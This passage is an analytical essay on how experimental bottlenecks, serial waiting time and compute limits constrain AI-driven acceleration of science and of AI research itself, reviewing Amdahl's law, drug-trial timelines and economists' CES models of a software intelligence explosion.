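In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out a limit on computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program limits the gain. The same reasoning applies to any job. If a fraction p of its time goes on work that someone can make s times faster, the whole job becomes S times faster, where

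S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for results. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about two days. The project still takes just over four years, so

S = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/1,000) ≈ 2.5.

An AI that thought only ten times faster would finish in 4.6 years, and a further hundredfold increase in speed would save only seven months. Halving the waiting time would save another two years and make the project five times faster overall.

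Amdahl's law is a special case of the formula for substitutes and complements, where I is the speed of thinking, K is the speed of experiments, and ρ = −1, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The law assumes that researchers do no thinking while they wait for results. If they could do two of their six years of thinking during the waits, the project would take eight years before any speedup, and even infinitely fast thinking could only halve that.

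Yudkowsky and Soares accept this arithmetic, which they also use in their shopping trip example, but they deny that the four years of waiting are fixed.

### Steps that have to follow one another

Serial time is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, so working in parallel cannot shorten it. Amodei roughly estimates that biology experiments take days or weeks in cells, months or more in animals, and years in people, or decades if they measure long-term outcomes.

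Some of these times are hard to reduce. Many human cell lines take about a day to double in number, so growing one cell into a million takes about 20 days. The standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats lasts two years, which is most of a rat's life. Phase 1 drug trials, which mainly test safety, typically take several months. Phase 2 trials, which test for signs that the drug works, take up to two years, and phase 3 trials, which test it on a large group, take one to four. Companies usually run the phases in order because each result helps them decide whether to expose more people to the drug.

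Other steps can run side by side. If each test for contamination takes a week, the ten pooled tests that find one bad vial among 1,000 also take a week in total, because the researcher can choose all ten pools in advance and test them at the same time. A researcher who instead tests half of the vials, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, also needs about ten tests but waits ten weeks. A chemist who wants to make a drug less toxic usually has to work one step at a time too, since the next version of the molecule depends on what went wrong with the last one.

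Money can sometimes shorten a single trial by paying for more patients. Suppose a trial needs about 300 relapses to show whether a drug prevents them, and 10 percent of patients relapse each year. With 3,000 patients the trial takes a year, and with 1,500 it takes a little over two. But a side effect that takes five years to appear won't show up in a one-year trial, however many patients take part.

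The COVID vaccines are an extreme case of fast design followed by slower testing. Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorized it in December. Faster design could have saved at most two days out of eleven months. The design took only two days because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses, so a smarter team might have saved more time by preparing earlier or planning quicker trials.

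### Six ways around a slow test

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to avoid or shorten a slow test. Their costs differ a great deal.

Reusing old observations is usually the fastest approach, because the data already exist. It fails when the data can't settle the question, and it can also leave researchers confident in a wrong answer. For years, studies of women's health records suggested that taking hormones after menopause protected the heart. In a large randomized trial published in 2002, women taking a common combination of hormones had slightly more heart disease than women taking a placebo. In the earlier studies, women who chose to take hormones had tended to be healthier and richer to begin with. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed one of the old data sets as if it came from a trial, and got results close to the real trial's. This gives some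 support to the view that people use existing data badly, although the researchers already knew the trial's result.

A second option is to find a faster test that predicts the result of the slow one. For example, engineers heat parts to age them quickly. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so a part kept 40 °C hotter than normal ages 16 times faster, and five years of wear takes less than four months. This method fails if the heat causes damage that would never happen in normal use, such as softening a plastic seal.

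Quick tests in medicine can mislead in the same way. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. In a large American trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. Researchers usually have to run a slow test at least once to learn whether a quick one can replace it. Amodei thinks a reliable quick measure of human aging may be the most important thing missing from aging research, since without one, each test of a treatment could take decades.

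Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a faster civilization need not have waited for an eclipse to test general relativity, because clocks on satellites could have tested it in less than a day. They add that this requires space flight. It also requires extremely accurate clocks, and in 1919 nobody had either, so someone would have had to build both first.

Running many unreliable tests at once works well if their errors are independent. If each test is right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of 15 is right 95 percent of the time. But tests of the same kind often share a flaw. If their errors have a correlation of r, then n tests reduce random error only as much as

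n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, a hundred tests are worth about nine, and an unlimited number are worth ten. Simultaneous tests also need more equipment.

Combining several tests in one experiment, as with the pooled vials, saves equipment as well as time. In 1946 the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs that can test 11 factors in 12 runs by changing about half of the factors in each run. Testing every combination of 11 factors, each with two settings, would take 2,048 runs. If two factors matter only in combination, the shorter design can make a factor that does nothing appear to have an effect. More thought can help interpret complicated results, but it can't separate effects that the design mixed together.

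Faster instruments cost time before they save any. If an instrument takes B years to build and makes tests k times faster, it pays off only when the remaining tests would have taken longer than

B × k / (k − 1)

years. An instrument that takes two years to build and speeds up testing tenfold is worth building if there are more than about 2.2 years of testing left. In the ten-year project, it would cut the four years of waiting to 2.4. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine experiments that take instructions directly from a computer, without slow humans running back and forth. That would remove the delays people cause, but cells would grow no faster.

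The last option is to prepare for several outcomes and skip the test. Yudkowsky and Soares cite GPS satellites with two clocks, one for each theory of gravity. In fact, American engineers launched a test satellite in 1977 with a relativity correction that they could switch on after launch. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the amount Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched it on. So they ran the test, but had made sure they would have a working clock whatever the result.

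Preparing for several outcomes gets expensive when each one requires building something. In 2020 the US government spent over $10 billion on COVID vaccines, partly so that factories could produce several of them before anyone knew which would work. This saved months but risked wasting money on vaccines that failed. The method also becomes impractical when many uncertain choices depend on one another. Five questions with ten plausible answers each have 100,000 possible combinations of answers. If each list of ten has a 90 percent chance of including the right answer, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent.

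Most of these methods shorten the wait, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that applying Amdahl's law with a fixed waiting time is too pessimistic. But parallel tests, new instruments and backup designs generally save time by using more capital. An AI with little money would have to rely more on old data, clever proxies and combined tests.

### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project to show how intelligent people keep finding and removing bottlenecks. Their figures for the schedule and budget match the official ones. The project began in October 1990, and its leaders announced its completion in April 2003 at a cost of about $2.7 billion. The sequence they announced covered about 92 percent of the genome, and researchers did not fill in the rest until 2022. Even if the project counts as complete in 2003, it took 12.5 years instead of the planned 15, which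 is only 1.2 times faster.

The speedup within the project was much greater. In March 1999 the laboratories had sequenced less than a fifth of the genome, and by June 2000 they had a rough draft of about 90 percent. Most of this work happened about three years before the project ended, though Yudkowsky and Soares place it in the final two years. Researchers spent much of the remaining time filling gaps and correcting errors.

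New machines made this burst possible. With the older ones, technicians had to pour slabs of gel and load the DNA samples by hand. The new ones used thin tubes instead of slabs, loaded the samples automatically and could run all day with little attention. Celera, a company founded in 1998 to sequence the genome before the public project did, installed about 300 of them. At a list price of about $300,000 each, they came to some $90 million. The largest public laboratories also bought new machines in bulk, with extra money from the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. By June 2000 the public laboratories were reading more than 1,000 letters of DNA a second, enough to read the whole genome once in about 37 days.

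It is hard to say exactly how much of the speed came from buying machines, because engineers first had to invent a better one and laboratories then had to buy hundreds. Better chemistry, better software and the race with Celera also helped. But a group of brilliant researchers with the machines of 1990 and no money for new ones could not have produced the draft in 15 months. The task was also unusually easy to divide, since a laboratory can read one stretch of DNA without knowing what is in another.

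The later history supports Yudkowsky and Soares better. In 2022 a Stanford team reported sequencing a patient's genome in just over five hours. The team had the original genome as a guide and used many sequencing units in parallel, so the comparison with 12.5 years is unfair. Still, two decades of better instruments had removed nearly all the waiting from a task that once took years.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

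Amodei's estimate of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years amounts to a tenfold speedup. If biology were one long project, Amdahl's law would require unavoidable waiting to make up no more than a tenth of its present length. Amodei replies largely that biology is many projects, most of which don't need to wait for one another.

Amodei thinks smarter scientists could make hundreds of major discoveries, and that many, perhaps most, of these are independent of each other. If so, ten groups can make ten discoveries in the time one discovery now takes, even if no single discovery arrives sooner. He also observes that successful projects are often small and poorly funded at first, and that promising ideas often go years without support. An AI that recognized good ideas earlier could save those years without speeding up any experiment.

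Amodei accepts the common objection that an AI cannot get good answers from bad data, but replies that the AI he has in mind would be a "virtual biologist" that collects better data.

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. He points out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months (counting from the first trial injections to emergency authorization, with full approval coming later) and argues that two months would have been enough. He concludes that a very good drug could take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts needed to get it right.

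On these assumptions, there is time for five to ten rounds of trials in five to ten years, but only one in a single year, so Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year. Everything would have to work the first time, including the animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories.

The estimate of one year per drug is probably the weakest part of the argument. The COVID vaccine trials gave an answer within months because the virus was spreading widely enough to infect enough of their tens of thousands of volunteers, and because the vaccines were about 95 percent effective. A treatment meant to slow a disease over ten years can't show its full benefit in one, however large the effect. Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell and animal experiments, or simulations, that predict results in people more accurately, so that fewer trials fail. Biologists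 would still have to check these faster proxies against results in patients.

### Why growth cannot become infinite while each cycle takes time

Waiting also affects forecasts about AI that helps to build better AI. A common model is

dA/dt = k·A^r,

where A measures the AI's capability and dA/dt is how fast it improves. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

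In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this equation lets every improvement feed back into research instantly. In reality, developers have to design and build a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore uses separate cycles. After cycle n, capability rises from Aₙ to

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ),

and cycle n takes a time Tₙ. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many cycles finish before it. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold: the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and the improvements add up without limit.

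An infinite series of improvement cycles can finish in a finite time only if the cycles shrink towards zero fast enough. If they last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they all finish within one year. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the cycles keep shrinking. Larger improvements cannot compensate for cycles that shrink too slowly. If every cycle took a month and multiplied capability by a trillion, capability would still be finite on every date.

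Ord gives an example from Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on them take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. For this to happen, people or machines would have to build each new generation of chips in half the time of the last, eventually in less than a second.

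Ord doesn't think anyone in the field expects an infinite AI. In practice, growth depends on how short the cycles can get. Rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord expects the short cycles to run out of improvements quickly if the longer ones make no progress.

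If cycles stop shrinking but each still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. This can be very fast, since doubling every month multiplies capability by 4,096 in a year. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup, which packs a decade of AI research into each year, could be dangerous. So the result rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but not growth too fast for people to respond to.

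### Where scientists are waiting now

Scientists already report that ideas are arriving faster than they can test them. In July 2026, Google DeepMind concluded that AI agents have made ideas abundant and easy to produce, while "validation", its term for testing an idea in the real world, remains slow and costly. It sees the gap widening in most fields. It is investing in automated laboratories but warns that they suit only some fields.

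Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, because a computer can check the results. But one of the company's researchers worries about "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. Mathematicians still need time to understand a proof that a computer has checked.

Google DeepMind has an interest in this argument, since it sells the agents and asks governments to pay for more laboratories. A survey gives some independent support, though Google employees helped run it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. A scientist who does 40 hours of work in 33 is working about 1.2 times as fast.

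About 44 percent of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. About 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said that it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work.

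These are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users. A laboratory with a longer list of untested ideas will discover more from the same number of experiments if the new ideas are better, and will waste time sorting through them if they are worse. Codreanu and colleagues did not measure whether the ideas were better or worse, but some scientists told them that AI was steering research towards safer questions.

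Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much more scientists could produce if AI did all their non-physical work, based on about 207,000 research sessions and a survey of 528 scientists. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the main results. Scientists in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. Automating the rest would multiply their output by three to four on the same budget, compared with 15 to 16 in the most computational fields. With the AI available in 2026, the estimated multiple is 1.41 in chemistry and about 2 in computing and statistics.

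A 40 percent share of physical work happens to match the ten-year project, for which Amdahl's law gives a limit of 2.5. Anthropic's figure is higher, probably because its model lets laboratories use the time they save on thinking to do more physical work. The figure is also based on hours of labor, which are a poor guide to how long a result takes to arrive. A culture can sit in an incubator for two weeks and need hardly any work, so a laboratory might produce four times as many results a year while each one took nearly as long as before. The model also leaves out part of the cost of equipment and materials, which would matter more if laboratories ran four times as many experiments.

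Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98 percent of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the question was about a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI. The answers are forecasts that nobody has yet compared with actual results.

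### Drugs discovered with AI

So far, AI has shortened the part of drug development before human trials much more than the trials themselves. In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner announced a trial of what they called the first AI-designed drug. They said the early research had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. The partner dropped the drug after its first trial.

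Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company says it had a candidate within 18 months and started testing it in people within 30. In results published in June 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups, so a larger and longer trial is still needed to confirm the benefit. The results came about three years after the first human dose, a longer period than all the earlier work took.

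Physics simulations and machine learning helped researchers discover zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Its owner, Takeda, began phase 3 trials, the last stage of testing, in late 2023 and announced in December 2025 that they had succeeded. Two years is within the normal range for phase 3.

If a drug normally takes five years before trials and seven years in trials, halving the first part cuts the total from 12 years to 9.5, making the process about 26 percent faster. The savings may be even smaller for reading and analysis, the most automated step. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes AI systems that do weeks or months of this work in hours. Removing two months from a 12-year project makes it about 1 percent faster. In September 2026, Hall judged that AI's advances in mathematics had no equivalent in drug discovery.

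AI could still save a lot of time by choosing drugs that fail less often. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of molecules discovered with AI. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, where a drug has to show signs of working, four of ten succeeded, which is about average, although ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion. The molecules seem to have been safer than most, but there was no sign yet that AI had become better at predicting which ones would help patients.

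A higher success rate saves time only for a company that tests its candidates one after another. If twice as many candidates succeed, such a company can expect to find a working drug after half as many failures, each of which may take years. A company that can afford to test all its candidates at once gets its first success at about the same time as before, but saves the money it would have spent on the failures.

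## Intelligence and computing power in AI research

An AI researcher can test a new idea on computers, without growing cells or recruiting patients. A typical experiment trains a small model with one change to the method, such as a different mix of training data, and checks whether it learns faster. The main equipment is computer chips, and outsiders can estimate how many a company uses, what they cost and how many researchers share them. Economists have therefore come closer to measuring whether intelligence can replace capital in AI research than in any other kind of research.

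The question matters for how fast AI could improve. If AIs do AI research, better AIs could find better algorithms, which would produce still better AIs, all on the same chips. This self-sustaining acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion. But if good ideas are useless until they have been tested on many chips, the acceleration might soon stop.

### The CES function and its ceilings

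Most of the models use the same formula for substitutes and complements as before, which economists call the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (α·L^ρ + (1 − α)·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Y is the pace of progress in AI software. L is cognitive labor, whether people or AIs do it, and K is experimental compute, the computing power used for experiments. α is the weight on labor. If L and K both equal 1 today, so does Y.

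If ρ is negative, even unlimited labor can raise Y only to a ceiling of (1 − α)^(1/ρ)·K, which equals 2^(−1/ρ) when α = 0.5 and K = 1. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = L^α·K^(1−α), and the ceiling disappears. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labor grows while compute stays fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
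|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The two inputs enter the formula in the same way, so if ρ is negative and the number of researchers stays fixed, buying more chips can also speed up progress only up to a limit.

### Epoch AI's argument from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this kind of model to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had earlier estimated that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. It now thinks that assumption is probably wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. Of the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and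 the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but accepts that it doesn't show how easily thought could replace them.

Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used one from American manufacturing, where the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated that σ between labor and capital is 0.7. Epoch AI says that with a value this low, an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. In the formula, σ = 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of 5.

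Epoch AI also points out that programmers have been automating their own work for decades, first with libraries of ready-made code and later with AI tools, without setting off an explosion. It calls all this evidence low-quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, but it thinks people should treat an explosion as unlikely by default.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answered this argument in Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks. He puts economists' estimates of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, but doubts that any of them apply to AI research.

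One reason is that the estimates describe what happens when a firm has more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If they are right, replacing median researchers with the best existing ones would speed up progress more than an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs could with ρ at −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but TasteVal's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the best human experts supports the same conclusion.

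The estimates also come from a narrow range of conditions. In the data economists use, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply cognitive labor by thousands or millions. In the CES function, doubling labor speeds up output by 38 percent when ρ is −0.4 and by 41 percent when ρ is 0. Multiplying labor by a thousand gives 4.9-fold and 32-fold speedups for the same two values. Nobody has checked whether the function still works that far from the data, and economists adopted it partly because it is mathematically convenient.

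Over longer periods, economists tend to find values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms with plenty of workers and few machines eventually invent methods that suit that mix. Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganize research in days or weeks instead of years. This is possible, but the AIs would probably have to test their new methods, which also takes compute.

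Davidson's most important reply is that the number of experiments isn't fixed even if the number of chips is. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. A skeptic might answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that those runs use up whatever compute is available. Davidson replies that the world's chips can run far fewer such experiments than ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed. The number of researchers grew a great deal over the same period, which may have made up for the lost experiments, but that would support Davidson's claim that thought can replace experiments.

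Davidson adds that there are several routes to better AI, and that it is enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might learn enough from small models, write better software around an existing model or have models generate their own training data. All three still require testing, since someone has to check that the new data or software helps, but some of the tests need far less compute than training a large model.

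Davidson notes that enough AIs could in principle do all of an experiment's arithmetic through their own reasoning, so cognitive labor could fully replace experimental compute. This matters little in practice, because AIs themselves run on chips, and doing the arithmetic by reasoning would use far more computing power than running the experiment.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, based partly on the judgment that a maximum speedup below 10 is implausible because abundant AI labor could do so much to improve ideas, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. Someone who expects a lower maximum has no reason to accept this range. Davidson also says that values within the range give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but a thousandfold increase already gives a speedup of 10 when ρ is −0.2 and 32 when ρ is 0.

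Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as an efficiency gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, within a year and with no new hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 percent. If efficiency now triples each year, a gain that large would normally take about ten and a half years, so research would have to go more than ten times faster on average, and faster still if good ideas became harder to find. That speedup is impossible if ρ is −0.4, and would take over a thousand times today's cognitive labor if ρ is −0.2.

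### What the formula implies about the past

A commenter on Davidson's post raised a more basic objection to the formula. Suppose that AI companies had today's researchers but only a man with an abacus to do their calculations. An economist there could set ρ to −0.4 and conclude, absurdly, that no number of modern chips would make AI progress more than a few times faster. Or suppose that today's chips existed but only one slow researcher worked on AI. The same reasoning would lead to the equally absurd conclusion that billions of superintelligent colleagues could barely help him.

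The history of AI research raises a similar problem. The commenter estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, when a program called AlexNet started the current boom by winning an image-recognition contest. Frontier research labor has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs were in balance in 2012 and labor has grown 3,000-fold since, the first 3,000-fold growth in compute would have kept them in balance. With ρ at −0.4, the remaining growth of about 30,000-fold would have made research only about 5.4 times faster, so companies would have wasted most of the money they spent on the additional compute.

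Defenders of a low σ can avoid this result by assuming that compute was so scarce in 2012 that hiring more researchers would have achieved almost nothing. The commenter finds this hard to believe, because even a hundredth of today's compute, the level of three or four years earlier, seems to have been enough for more researchers to make a real difference. If so, the growth in compute since then should have left plenty of room for more labor to speed up research.

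Davidson found the objection persuasive and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2. The objection is a good argument against applying the simple formula over such a wide range, but it doesn't show that thought can replace compute without limit. A different formula could fit the past and still have a ceiling. For example, researchers may need larger experiments as the models they are improving get larger.

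### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Instead of borrowing a number from factories, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is a CES function of research compute and labor, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Once an AI can do a researcher's job, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so labor, L, grows along with A.

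If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if φ itself is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which seems unlikely. This condition applies only to acceleration that never stops, so even with σ below 1, progress could become many times faster before it levelled off.

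To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. A company that wants the most research for its money should choose its inputs so that

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the cost of a unit of compute. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and the company raises its ratio of compute to researchers by more than 1 percent, σ is above 1. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper and salaries rose. Companies increased their compute per employee so much that the estimate of σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this evidence compute and thought are strong substitutes.

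Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could support, meaning experiments as large as the company's biggest training runs. Compute had become cheaper per unit, but those runs had grown so fast that each frontier-scale experiment cost much more than before. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thought is useless without extra frontier-scale experiments.

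Both estimates depend on rough data. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run constant. The data therefore cannot show whether companies cut back on such experiments as they became more expensive, which would have been a sign of substitution. Davidson believes the number did fall substantially. If so, the second estimate probably makes thought and experiments look harder to substitute for each other than they are. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources.

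The two results still help identify the disagreement, which is over whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. If they do, compute is plentiful and greater intelligence can get more out of it. If ideas have to be tested at nearly full scale, even a superintelligence would have to wait for chips. The data from these four companies cannot show which is closer to the truth.

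### The models of 2026

Two models from the autumn of 2026 assess whether AI progress is already close to sustaining its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace an improvement in algorithms through a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort yields better algorithms. They multiply the effects of these three steps to determine whether the loop gains strength.

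They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

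The actual figure seems to be lower than 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is too high, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 15 percent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

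The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect appears to be growing. But it could shrink again if experiments became the bottleneck, because making researchers more capable would then help less. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best arguments against an acceleration, and call Whitfill and Wu's findings on substitution inconclusive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into tasks. AI can improve by learning to do a larger share of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. If AIs can do a share s of the tasks and people have to do the rest, then even unlimited AI labor cannot raise research output above

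L / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is now human labor and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. AIs that could do half of the tasks would then speed up research at most 5.9 times, while AIs that could do 90 percent might speed it up 370 times. But AIs that can do more tasks without becoming more efficient only spread the same computing power more thinly, so an explosion needs both kinds of improvement.

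Tadepalli estimates AI capability from the length of the tasks that AIs can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This is more than fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Efficiency gains are much closer to the minimum. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires at least 2 times.

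When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 trials. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. The result is also very sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ about tenfold. Most importantly for the dispute about experiments, the model includes no compute for running them. All its compute runs the AIs that do the thinking, so the 49 percent figure depends on the assumption that they can always test their ideas.

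Both models extrapolate from years in which training runs were growing, so they may overstate how much algorithms contribute on their own. Tadepalli cites a study of language-model algorithms by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the remaining factor of 2.6 is the same at every size. If companies could no longer enlarge their training runs, new algorithms might help much less than past ones did.

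Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that they do but expects the effect to be small. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. Someone who looks back over a decade of growing runs would credit the algorithm with the whole fourfold gain, although most of it appears only in larger runs. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and run sizes change much less in that time, so the companies' own figures should contain little of this error. The companies have not published the data that would confirm this.

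More recent evidence suggests AI has sped up research considerably. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, for reasons that plausibly include AI's own work and not just more compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a METR investigation of Anthropic to argue that the company has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. A doubling weakens Epoch AI's point that automation had brought no dramatic speedup, but it hardly helps to find ρ, because every row of the table allows progress to double or nearly double, and Anthropic's stock of chips was growing at the same time.

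### What the companies say about compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and outsiders have usually overestimated how many operations it used. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

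The same day, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that these models include some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply to the post points out that "most" does not rule out the company's very strongest models having used more.

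A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million if an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. That is cheap by the industry's standards. The research needed to plan the run costs much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not end up in a product.

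Kaplan's two statements are therefore compatible. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, but researchers use a lot of compute to find them. Anyone who learns how a new algorithm works can then use it without repeating the experiments. backslashN worries that better algorithms will undermine plans to control AI by monitoring large computing centers, because smaller ones may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

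### What the spending shows

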